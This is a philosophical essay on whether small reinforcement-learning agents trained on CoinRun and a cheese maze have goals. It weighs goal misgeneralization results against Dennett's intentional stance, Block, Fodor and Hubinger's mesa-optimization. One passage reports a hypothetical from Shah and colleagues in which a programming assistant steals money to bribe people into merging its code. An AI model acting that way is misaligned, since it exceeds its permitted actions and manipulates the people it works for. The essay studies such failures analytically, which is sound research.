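# The Intentional Stance and Instrumentalism about Goals in Small Neural Policies

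## The CoinRun and maze agents, and the dispute about their goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People often take this stance towards one another, animals and chess computers. In 2021 and 2022, machine-learning researchers took it towards some fairly small neural networks that they had trained to play simple video games, one about a coin and one about a piece of cheese. When the researchers moved the coin and the cheese after training, the networks still played skilfully but went to the wrong place. The researchers described the networks as pursuing a goal that nobody had meant to give them. Researchers and philosophers still disagree about whether such a network has a goal or whether it is just convenient to describe it as having one.

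The failure itself goes by the name of goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it apart from a more ordinary kind of breakdown. An agent that finds itself out of distribution, meaning in situations that differ systematically from those of its training, may simply flounder. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues produced this sort of failure by changing the contrast of the game's picture, so that the agent's observations were corrupt and its skills no longer carried over. In goal misgeneralization the skills do carry over. The agent stays competent but appears to pursue something other than what the training reward paid for. (A version of the paper from 2021 called the same thing an "objective robustness failure".)

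### Reward, policy, actor and critic

Both agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, which in these games is the pixels on the screen, and picks an action, such as moving right or jumping. The game then produces the next screen and sometimes a reward, which is a number. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward become more probable in similar situations. The result is a policy, a function that takes an observation and returns a probability for each action.

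The reward is part of the training procedure, not the finished policy. The CoinRun network takes in pixels, and nothing in them marks a coin as worth ten points. Deleting the reward from the game's code after training would not change how the policy plays. Knowing exactly what the designers rewarded is therefore not enough to determine the agent's goal.

Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic design, in which one network has two outputs that share most of their layers. The actor chooses the actions, so it is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the present position. During training, the algorithm makes an action, such as a jump, more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated. After training, the critic's estimate has no effect on what the character does. The distinction matters a little when discussing "the agent's goal", because Langosco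 and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different things in CoinRun. The actor's behaviour fitted a goal of moving right, while the critic's estimates fitted a goal of reaching the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues built modest networks from an existing image-processing design called IMPALA. They left out the recurrent parts, which would have carried information between time steps, and gave the network only the current frame. This made the policy feedforward, meaning that it computes each action in a single pass through a fixed number of layers and has no memory of earlier steps. A trained policy therefore gives the same action probabilities whenever the same screen appears. They trained the networks with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far any one update can shift the policy. A typical run covered 100,000 levels and 200 million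 time steps and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

The levels came from adapted versions of Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates each level afresh. Because the levels vary so much, an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a sequence of key presses. It has to learn to handle pits and enemies wherever they appear, which is why its skills carry over to a new kind of level.

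### The coin

CoinRun is a two-dimensional running and jumping game. Cobbe and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well a trained agent performs on levels it has not seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and hitting one kills the character. Collecting the coin gives the only reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

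Langosco and colleagues kept this arrangement for training. The coin always lay at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and was worth 10 points. Rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin a hundred steps away was worth about nine tenths of one at hand, which gave a mild advantage to getting there quickly. For the test, they put the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. The agent dodged and jumped much as before, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. If it had fallen into pits or stood still, the natural conclusion would have been that it could no longer play, and there would have been little reason to explain its behavior in terms of goals.

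The intended objective was to reach the coin, but in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end therefore earned the same reward, and more training on those levels could not have distinguished them. Langosco and colleagues call "go right" the agent's behavioural objective, meaning the objective it appears, from its behaviour, to be optimizing. It is also a proxy goal, because it coincided with the intended objective in training but diverges from it elsewhere. They acknowledge that other proxies, such as heading for a tall wall, would fit the same runs, although their further tests favoured "move right" for the actor.

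They then trained a series of agents, each with a different share of levels in which the coin was placed at random, and tested all of them on levels with randomly placed coins. When just 2 percent of the training levels (about 2,000 of the usual 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. So the network could learn to find a coin and go to it, but the original training levels had never rewarded that more than running right.

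Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind and got the same failure. They also found that a small change to training fixed it. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then handle coins anywhere in the level.

It is less clear how thoroughly the original agent disregarded the coin. A character that runs right through a level will bump into a good many coins by accident, so a raw count of coins means little without something to compare it with. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, retrained the standard agent as a foil for their company's own algorithm, and it collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. That may sound like a respectable score for an agent that is supposed to be after something else. But a crude script that switched at random between moving right,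 jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the gap of 3.63 points came from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. They also caught it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. (Their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues. One of the latter confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines.)

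Making the coin invisible gives a cleaner comparison. Shah and colleagues did this and found that their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin appeared on the screen, which is evidence against any real tendency to steer towards it. However, their agent had a network with a memory and was trained with a different algorithm from the feedforward agents of Langosco and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues computed a similar baseline for their own agents and found that even those trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than a policy blind to the coin would have. The coin may therefore have influenced where these agents went, so "it goes right" was probably never a complete description of them. The influence cannot have been strong, though, because they regularly ran past the coin.

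### The cheese

The maze experiment follows a suggestion by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A mouse has to find its way through a maze to a piece of cheese. In the original Procgen game, the cheese is placed at random. Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the top right corner during training, then placed it at random again for the test. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

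In CoinRun, an agent can get a long way with a steady bias towards the right and some skill at jumping. In the mazes, a fixed preference for "up" and "right" would leave the mouse stuck in dead ends. Kruskal's algorithm generates mazes in which exactly one route connects any two open squares, and the route to the top-right corner can begin by leading away from it. The network therefore has to take account of the walls, and an observer who watches the mouse make a long detour and still arrive at the corner will find it very natural to say that it was trying to get there.

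The team also trained maze agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region in the top right corner, enlarging the region from one agent to the next, up to a size of 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But they kept treating the corner as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising, because by then the corner was no longer a perfect guide. In CoinRun, by contrast, altering just 2 percent of levels made a large difference. One possible reason is that a randomly placed coin can be anywhere, whereas the corner is still a good guide to cheese placed near it. This can't fully explain the difference, since the CoinRun agents of Shah and colleagues needed to see coins only in the last fifth of the level.

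*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines how one of the networks from this series works. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 region, and is easy to confuse with the agent trained with the cheese fixed in the corner, which behaves differently. This network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others, and reaches neither in a few. "It wants the corner" is therefore not an adequate summary of this network, even if a summary only has to predict well.

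### What the dispute is about

No one seriously disputes what the CoinRun agent does, but there is disagreement about what kind of claim "the CoinRun agent wants to go right" makes. It might mean that something inside the network plays the part of an aim and causes the running and jumping. Or it might be a convenient summary, like "water seeks its own level", which is short and usually right but doesn't imply that water is looking for anything. A large collection of contextual heuristics, which are learned rules of the form "when the screen looks like this, press that", could in principle produce the same runs without referring to any outcome. From the outside, an agent built out of such rules may look just like one with an aim.

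Whether the agent has a goal, or "wants" only summarizes its behavior, might matter because people want to draw conclusions from these games about more capable systems. A summary covers only the cases it was based on. If the agent has a goal, we would also expect it to find another way when the usual one is blocked, and to get better at achieving the goal as it becomes more capable. Langosco and colleagues have something like this in mind when they argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal could be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, while mere incompetence causes accidents. Shah and colleagues extend this to an imagined programming assistant that has learned to want people to click "merge" on its code and steals money to bribe them. If "wants" literally describes both the coin agent and the assistant, the coin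 experiment is a small example of the danger. If it only summarizes the coin agent's behavior, someone has to explain why the experiment is evidence about systems like the assistant.

Instrumentalism about goals holds that ascribing a goal to a system is justified if it helps predict the system's behaviour, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour. In the 2021 version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues understood the behavioural objective in roughly this way, as a goal under the intentional stance, and Shah and colleagues state outright that their definition requires no internal representation of a goal. Internal accounts hold that a system has a goal only if it contains a particular kind of structure or process, such as a stored target that steers its actions or a search through possible plans. Mini and colleagues studied the maze network with internal goals in mind, and they reported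 finding channels that track the cheese.

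## Dennett's intentional stance and its critics

Instrumentalism about goals comes largely from Dennett, but he revised his account over twenty years into one that was not quite instrumentalist. The successive versions imply different conclusions about the coin and maze agents.

### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, began with the problem of predicting a chess-playing computer's next move. One way is to take the physical stance and work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett thought this would work in principle but that nobody would ever finish the calculation. In practice, people save the physical stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

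A person taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that each part will do its job. Someone who knows the chess program can predict its move by following its instructions. Similarly, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

The intentional stance adds to the design stance the assumption that the design is good. A person playing against a chess computer predicts its move by asking what the most rational move would be, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has. Dennett believed that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance, so looking for the best move was the only method left.

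A trained policy fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Following the network's arithmetic from the pixels to the action probabilities counts as the design stance, because it amounts to following a program's instructions. But Dennett also said that a design divides a system into parts with functions, and nobody assigned functions to the parts of these networks. The training algorithm changed the weights in whatever way brought more reward. Dennett later wrote that nature gets good design out of "locally uninterpretable activity", which has no purpose at first and only later takes on some modest role. That description also fits a trained network fairly well. An investigator can therefore calculate exactly what the maze network will do on any screen and still be unable to say what its parts are for.

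### The strategy applied to the mouse

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the intentional strategy in steps. Someone using it first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. They then predict that the system will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. The strategy is easy to try on the maze agent that always found its cheese in the top right corner during training.

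Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. The network receives a picture of the maze, so an observer credits the mouse with knowing its own location and those of the walls and the cheese. The policy is feedforward, so the observer credits it with no memories.

Desires are harder to attribute. For people, Dennett starts from a list that includes survival, food and comfort, but a simulated mouse needs none of these. The obvious substitute is what the mouse was trained to do, which was to reach the cheese.

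Only one route connects any two squares, so a rational mouse that wants the cheese will take the next step along the route to it. This prediction holds throughout training. It fails when the experimenters put the cheese somewhere else, because the mouse still heads for the top right.

When such a prediction fails, Dennett observed, people first suspect that the agent lacked some information or had different priorities, and they question its rationality only later. Perhaps, then, the mouse falsely believes that the cheese is still in the corner. Dennett allows false beliefs, but each one needs a story about how it arose, and here the story is strained because the cheese is in plain view. It is simpler to say that the mouse wants to be in the corner. Langosco and colleagues made essentially this repair. (The two repairs predict the same moves in these tests, which is an early sign of how many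 goals can fit one body of behaviour.)

Dennett's 1971 paper also describes moving the target to find out what an animal has learned. The psychologist B. F. Skinner hoped to predict behaviour from stimuli and bodily movements, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett imagined a mouse that had learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for food. If someone then moved the bar an inch further away, a mouse that had only learned a movement would take four steps and jab its nose into the air, but Dennett expected the mouse to take a fifth step.

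The maze agent does well on a test of this kind, because it finds the different series of moves that each new maze requires. The CoinRun agent does less well. Armstrong and colleagues observed it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall, which looks rather like the mouse jabbing at the air.

Dennett also described how the intentional stance becomes less useful as an observer discovers more lapses from rationality. Each lapse needs its own correction, and eventually the predictions become so cumbersome that it is easier to return to the design stance. The network that Mini and colleagues studied already has this problem to some degree, since it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. An observer can say that it wants both and add conditions for when each desire prevails, but with each condition the description looks less like a goal and more like a list of rules.

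### From the thermostat upwards

Dennett applied the intentional stance to clams and even to a thermostat, his minimal case, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room has reached the desired temperature. The thermostat has at most about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, and even that is generous, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

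Dennett then imagined engineers improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognize shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each improvement makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms, until in practice only one interpretation of its internal states makes sense. At that point, Dennett was willing to say that it has beliefs about heat. He thought the connections between a system and its surroundings become gradually more demanding, with no particular moment at which real representation begins.

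On this scale the maze network is much closer to the thermostat than to a person. If a programmer relabeled the mouse as a van and the cheese as a depot, the network's weights wouldn't need to change. The network couldn't control a boiler, though, because its behavior depends on walls and routes.

Dennett did want to exclude some objects from the intentional systems. A lectern behaves just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. But we already know the lectern will stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

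A similar doubt arises about "it wants to go right". Saying this of the crude script that collected the coin almost as often as the agent of Armstrong and colleagues would be pointless, since a description of the script's code is just as short and predicts just as much. The trained agent is a better candidate for this kind of description because it also avoids obstacles, and "it is trying to get to the right without dying" covers many different jumps.

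### The queen that came out early

In his 1977 essay "A Cure for the Common Code?", Dennett recalled a conversation in which the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the program did not explicitly represent, at any level, anything like "I should get my queen out early."

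Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quoted this passage and asked what in the program might make the remark true. He found several quite different possibilities:

- The program has a general rule about deploying its highest-rated piece, and while playing it sets itself the goal of deploying the queen. Cummins thought this case boring, because the goal is then explicit after all.
- The program considers moves by lower-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if none is good enough. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, so it gets to the queen too soon.
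- The program uses poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Here, Cummins said, the goal is "in the environment", and it is really the opponent's goal.
- The program contains an instruction to deploy the queen early. Cummins argued that it then executes a rule without believing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. To count as a belief, the rule would have to be something the program represents, can reason from and can reassess in the light of evidence.

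The third possibility is particularly relevant to the coin. "It wants to reach the end of the level" might fit because the network registers where the end is, or because the network tends to press right and the game's levels run from left to right. In the second case, the destination is specified by the level, not the network. Cummins compares this with directions to his house that mention only left and right turns and a parked car. A driver can get there by following them, but nobody could work out the address from them without a map.

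Dennett could answer that the queen comes out early in all four cases, so the designer's remark describes something real in each. This is correct as long as the program plays its usual opponents. Against someone who never attacks the knights, the program with poor tactics would not bring its queen out early, while the program with the explicit instruction still would. The remark describes both programs equally well until circumstances change, and goal misgeneralization concerns how programs behave after such a change.

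### When a pattern is real

In 1971 Dennett dismissed the worry about whether a chess computer "really" has beliefs, since he had claimed only that ascribing beliefs to it helps to predict its moves. Many readers understandably took this for instrumentalism. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain what more there was to his view. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which can't be found by taking an object apart but are part of a good description of real forces. He then proposed a test for whether a pattern is real.

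Imagine a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Every row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, so that the picture shows five black squares. Dennett called this pattern "bar code" and had a program print it several times, each time with some proportion of random errors. Anyone can transmit such a picture exactly by sending the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. According to Dennett, the picture contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than that. (He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that has no description shorter than the series itself.)

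A nearly perfect picture can be described very briefly as "bar code, except for the following dots". The more errors there are, the less space this description saves. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, an ideal code needs only about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits for the whole picture. If half are wrong, it needs all 900 bits and no pattern remains. So a pattern can be real even when a description of it is wrong about a quarter of the dots.

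The same test applies to the mouse. The raw data are a long list of screens and the network's move on each. "It takes the route to the top right corner, except in these cases" will be much shorter than that list if the exceptions are rare. Dennett notes in a footnote that one could name each picture and send only the name, but a system that could name every possible picture would need 900-bit names. How short a description can be therefore depends on the general language it is written in. "The route to the corner" is short for someone who already knows how to find routes through mazes. A fair count has to include that knowledge, which the Bayesian version of the stance is meant to include.

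Dennett rejected pure instrumentalism because he thought the success of the stance was a fact about the world. Astrology also has an elaborate vocabulary for describing people, but he pointed out that no one has got rich by betting on its predictions. At the end of the essay he declined to call his view either instrumentalism or realism because he thought the view was clearer than the labels.

Dennett's writings contain, or have suggested to readers, at least three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that goals are a useful fiction. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a passage from his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) about an emerging consensus that there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs or desires, but that people can hardly do without the words. If goals are only a useful fiction, an engineer who finds a better way to predict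 the mouse's behavior should stop talking about what it wants.

A stronger claim is that talk of goals describes a real pattern in behaviour. A philosopher who thinks that goals must be inside the head can accept this claim, because it leaves open whether having a goal involves anything beyond that pattern.

Dennett makes his strongest claim in *True Believers*, where he wrote that being reliably predictable by the intentional strategy is all there is to being a true believer. On this view, if "it wants the corner" reliably predicts the mouse's behaviour, then the mouse wants the corner, and examining the network's internals can only show how the network produces that want. The test runs with the moved cheese are good evidence for a real pattern, but they cannot establish the strongest claim, which is about what it is to have a goal. Even if the claim is true, the mouse is a marginal case,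 because Dennett's definition requires that the strategy predict behaviour "voluminously" as well as reliably, and a mouse that only walks through mazes gives it little behaviour to predict.

### Block's table

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written down in advance every possible hour-long exchange in which the machine's contributions are sensible. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the exchanges that begin with the conversation so far, picks one and types its next line. Its answers are always sensible, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

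Block's argument is about intelligence, but it extends easily to goals. He was willing to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked on different principles from ours. He only insisted that some ways of producing intelligent behaviour don't count as intelligent.

An obvious objection is that no one could build the machine. Block put the number of exchanges at roughly 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe, but replied that a claim about the concept of intelligence must also hold for merely possible machines. *True Believers* suggests a defence that is less concerned with possible machines. Dennett noted there that small increases in what a system has to do tend to multiply its internal complexity. Brains are finite and fast, so they must represent things efficiently, and anything we actually meet that behaves like a believer will therefore not be a table. This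 is plausible, but it shows only that behaviour is a good sign of the right internal organization, and the strongest claim needs more than that. Block similarly argued that anyone who adds a clause against combinatorial explosion to the definition of intelligence has already agreed that the internal process matters.

The defence fails for small mazes, because the table is easy to build. There are exactly 100,352 mazes with four rows of four junctions in which a single route joins any two squares, and each has 31 open squares. A table with about three million entries, small enough to fit on a phone, can therefore tell a mouse which way to step from every square of every such maze to reach the top right corner. We can predict this mouse's behaviour perfectly by assuming that it wants the corner, although it only looks up each step in the table. On Dennett's strongest claim, it wants the corner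 as much as any mouse could. Anyone who finds this hard to believe is already inclined to think that having a goal depends on a system's internal workings.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers another reply to Block, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A similar argument works for the mouse, which would get lost in a larger maze because the table has no entry for that maze. But the argument then depends heavily on which situations count as part of the mouse's behaviour, and a few successful tests will not be enough.

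The trained maze network is certainly not a table of this kind. There are 557,568,000 possible mazes with five rows of five junctions, and more than 32 trillion with six rows of six. The network has only 3.5 million weights and can handle mazes that were not in its training data, so it must be using some regularity in them. There are many ways to do this, including a collection of contextual heuristics about corridors and dead ends, which would also be far smaller than a table. So although the combinatorial explosion is good evidence that the network did not memorize its moves, it is no evidence that the network represents a goal.

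### Fodor's inner representations

Jerry Fodor, who argued with Dennett about this for decades, held that beliefs and desires are representations in the head. On his view they are sentences in a "language of thought", which the brain processes according to their form, much as a computer processes symbols. The main attraction of this view is that it explains how a desire can cause anything. If a mouse goes to the cheese because it wants the cheese, the wanting has to be something that can make its legs move. A pattern in its movements can't do that, because the pattern consists of the movements that need explaining.

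In *Real Patterns* Dennett called this view "industrial-strength Realism". As he describes it, the order we see in people's behaviour is a blurred image of a cleaner order in their brains, and an instrument that could read the brain's symbols would show that cleaner order directly.

One of Dennett's answers, in *True Believers*, was to separate two empirical claims. The first is that there is a real pattern in behaviour, which he considered beyond serious doubt. The second is that a pattern of roughly the same shape exists in the brain and produces the one in behaviour. He suspected that some version of the second claim would turn out to be true, but he objected to treating it as obvious.

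By 1991 Dennett stressed that order can arise without an orderly process. He produced another set of striped pictures by scattering black dots around five centres, then repeatedly placing a small window at random and changing all the dots in it to the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, though no step specified a bar. A mind might likewise follow a sensible rule without representing it, just as a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles without containing a statement of them.

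Dennett asked his readers to imagine a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect how many come in more than changing its colour will. He thought this was enough to show that what people believe about the sign makes a causal difference, in the ordinary sense in which experimenters vary one thing and see whether another changes.

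Some of these answers work better than others for a small network. Separating the two claims works very well because it makes Fodor's inner pattern something to look for. Researchers can do this in a small network because every weight and activation is available. The channels that Mini and colleagues reported as tracking the cheese are an example of the evidence such a search can produce.

The striped pictures show that neat behaviour may have an untidy source. But Dennett admitted that the voting procedure sometimes puts the edge of a bar one dot out of place, while the original program almost never does. He thought it could be rational to ignore this difference and just say "bar code". That is sensible for someone who only wants to describe the pictures, but someone who wants to know what a policy will do out of distribution is interested in exactly those cases where two similar-looking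 processes behave differently.

The sign in the restaurant window helps least in showing that a goal causes behaviour. Moving the cheese shows what the trained mouse responds to, but it doesn't vary the mouse's goal. Retraining comes closer. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few of the training levels and got agents that went for it more often, but this compares agents with different training histories and weights. To show that a goal causes the behaviour of one particular network, an experimenter would have to find something inside it that corresponds to the goal and change that. If this can be done, Fodor was right about that network at least in that something inside it corresponds to the goal, though it need not be anything like a sentence.

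Dennett probably would not have objected much to this conclusion. In 1971 he compared talk of beliefs, signals and commands to a loan, which a theorist must eventually repay by explaining the mechanism without assuming any intelligence in it. That explanation may take a long time for a human brain, but there is much less excuse for not having one for a network this small. He also said that a successful intentional prediction does not confirm any particular picture of how the system works. So by his own standards, correctly predicting that the mouse will go to the corner is no evidence that it has a target representation.

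### Whether goals depend on the observer

If a system has a goal only because attributing one helps an observer predict it, then it seems that the system would have no goal for a cleverer observer who could predict it without one. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians so intelligent that people are to them what thermostats are to engineers. The Martians can predict everything a person does from the motions of particles. It would be odd to conclude that whether people have beliefs depends on whether a person or a Martian is observing them.

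Dennett replied that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective matter. His imagined Martians can predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. But they miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. In another example, a woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and will buy some wine on the way. A human eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and has no idea how the human predicted it.

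With the maze network, people are in the Martian's position. They have all the weights, and an ordinary computer can compute the action probabilities for any screen in a fraction of a second. Chess computers were originally treated as rational agents because no other approach was manageable, and that reason does not hold for this network.

The argument of *Real Patterns* holds even when a system's workings are fully known, because Dennett tested it on such a system, John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and all others turn off. This rule is enough to predict everything perfectly. In principle, some ten trillion cells could be arranged to work as a general-purpose computer that plays chess. An observer who realizes this, even one who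 already knows the rule, can save work by predicting the pattern from a good chess move instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

Seeing the maze network as a corner-seeker saves far less computation than this, since running the network takes so little. But it still lets someone predict where the mouse will end up in thousands of mazes without running the network on any of them, using one sentence instead of 3.5 million numbers. Any observer who can find routes through mazes could use that sentence, so the pattern isn't only in the observer's mind. To that extent, Dennett's reply succeeds for a network that people can read completely.

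It is less successful at settling which pattern to choose. Dennett accepted that two observers might describe the same person differently, predict that person's behavior equally well overall and disagree about particular cases, with no deeper fact to show which of them was right. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, takes up a related difficulty in the philosophy of science, which is how to tell which of the many patterns in data are evidence of a phenomenon. Many of them would pass a test based on compression alone.

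Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that people build their models of the world by extracting real patterns from what they perceive. If so, everyday talk of wanting and trying is justified. But people learned to talk this way from observing one another and animals, and hardly from observing convolutional networks. When a mouse's long detour looks to us like trying to get somewhere, that is therefore rather weak evidence about the network.

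Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter test than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. Millhouse argues that when a system really has the pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. For the maze network, researchers might look for a short program that takes the network's activations and returns the square it is heading for. An interpretation that needed a long list of special cases would do badly on this test even if it fitted every run.

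## Accounts that require something inside the agent

Someone who doubts that the mouse with the look-up table wants the corner has to explain what that mouse lacks. Accounts range from the most demanding, which requires the mouse to compare possible plans against a stored objective, to the least demanding, which requires it to have learned its moves in the right way. This ranking is rough, because an account that requires very little machinery can still rule out goals in the trained maze network.

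### An objective and a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A car's route planner is an optimizer in this sense, because it uses a formula in its memory to compare routes and picks the fastest. The algorithm that trains a network is also an optimizer, because it searches possible weights for those that earn more reward.

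Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to distinguish what someone optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water. The resulting cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm and is not an optimizer.

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan argues against a definition of optimization that mentions only outcomes. On that definition, a system optimizes for something if there is more of it than there would be if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap meets this definition because it keeps water in the bottle that would otherwise spill. Filan gives Abram Demski at least half the credit for the example.

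Filan later noticed that the definition also fails in the other direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a thought experiment from moral philosophy, in which Alice decides to kill Bob without knowing that someone would have made her do it if she had wavered. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible. A maze version could have a mouse that carefully plans its route to the corner across a floor that would have slid any motionless object there anyway. The mouse would reach the corner with or without planning, so the definition implies that it optimizes for nothing. Filan viewed agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

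Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The base objective is whatever the training algorithm selects for, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected total reward. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective inside it the mesa-objective ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Nobody writes down the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training. The behavioural objective is what an observer would infer from what the system does.

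They illustrate the difference with an imagined maze. An agent is trained to reach a door, and all the doors in training are red. Someone then puts it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. The base objective was to reach doors, but if the agent reliably goes to the red objects, its behavioural objective is to reach red things. It has a mesa-objective only if it gets there by internal search. Similarly, for the mouse that ignores the displaced cheese, the base objective was the cheese and the behavioural objective is the corner, but the experiment does not show whether the mouse has a mesa-objective.

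One reason not to settle for the behavioural objective is that everything has one. An observer can credit a brick with an objective that gives a score of 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else. The brick is always optimal under this objective, but the observer learns nothing by attributing it.

The other reason is about prediction. If a trained network is a mesa-optimizer, its actions depend on the mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to go on pursuing the mesa-objective in unfamiliar surroundings. A set of contextual heuristics provides much less reason to expect this. They compare the difference to that between plants and people. Evolution selected both for reproductive success, but plants only carry out heuristics, whereas people can plan, and use this ability to build computers or to decide against having children.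 (Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and warn that it won't survive much scrutiny.)

The second reason depends on the assumption, which they acknowledge in a footnote, that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. They add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. They are worried about a system that steers the world in some coherent but unsafe direction, so their definition is partly a hypothesis about which mechanism would produce such a system.

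### Where search begins

A common objection is that neither "search" nor "explicitly represented" has a sharp boundary. Hubinger more or less granted this in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, where he called optimization notoriously difficult to define. It is easiest to see how serious the objection is by starting with a clear case of search and gradually removing the search.

A mouse controlled by R-Max, a learning algorithm described by the philosopher Butlin in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), would clearly have an explicit objective and an exhaustive search. R-Max keeps one table of where each action leads from each state and another of how much reward each state brings. The reward table is the objective. To search, R-Max calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the best sequence.

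A mouse with a shorter look-ahead can take exactly the same route to the corner, but it needs a stored number for each square that reflects how good it is to be there. With a look-ahead of one step, it compares the neighbouring squares and moves to the one with the highest number. With no look-ahead, it needs a number for each move from each square, and it makes the move with the highest number. Deep Q-Network (DQN), a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level, chooses its moves like this, although a neural network computes the numbers.

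Hubinger and colleagues presumably intend their definition to cover only systems that score each candidate by working out what it would lead to. Read literally, it covers even the last mouse, which goes through its possible outputs and picks the one with the highest score. An image classifier does the same with a thousand labels, yet they say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. Their example of a network that works out consequences in this way is TreeQN, which explores a tree of possible future states as part of computing the value of each action. Its designers built the tree search in, but Hubinger and colleagues think that a sufficiently flexible network might learn something similar.

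We can also make "explicitly represented" more precise by asking how much of a system a programmer must change to redirect it. To send the R-Max mouse somewhere else, the programmer only has to change a few entries in the reward table, and the mouse will plan a route to the new square. To redirect a mouse that uses a table of move scores, the programmer would have to rewrite the scores for a large part of the maze. There are surely systems in between, so this is a difference of degree, but an experimenter can measure it.

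The boundary is blurred, but I think the distinction still exists, since R-Max and the table of move scores are clearly on different sides of it.

 

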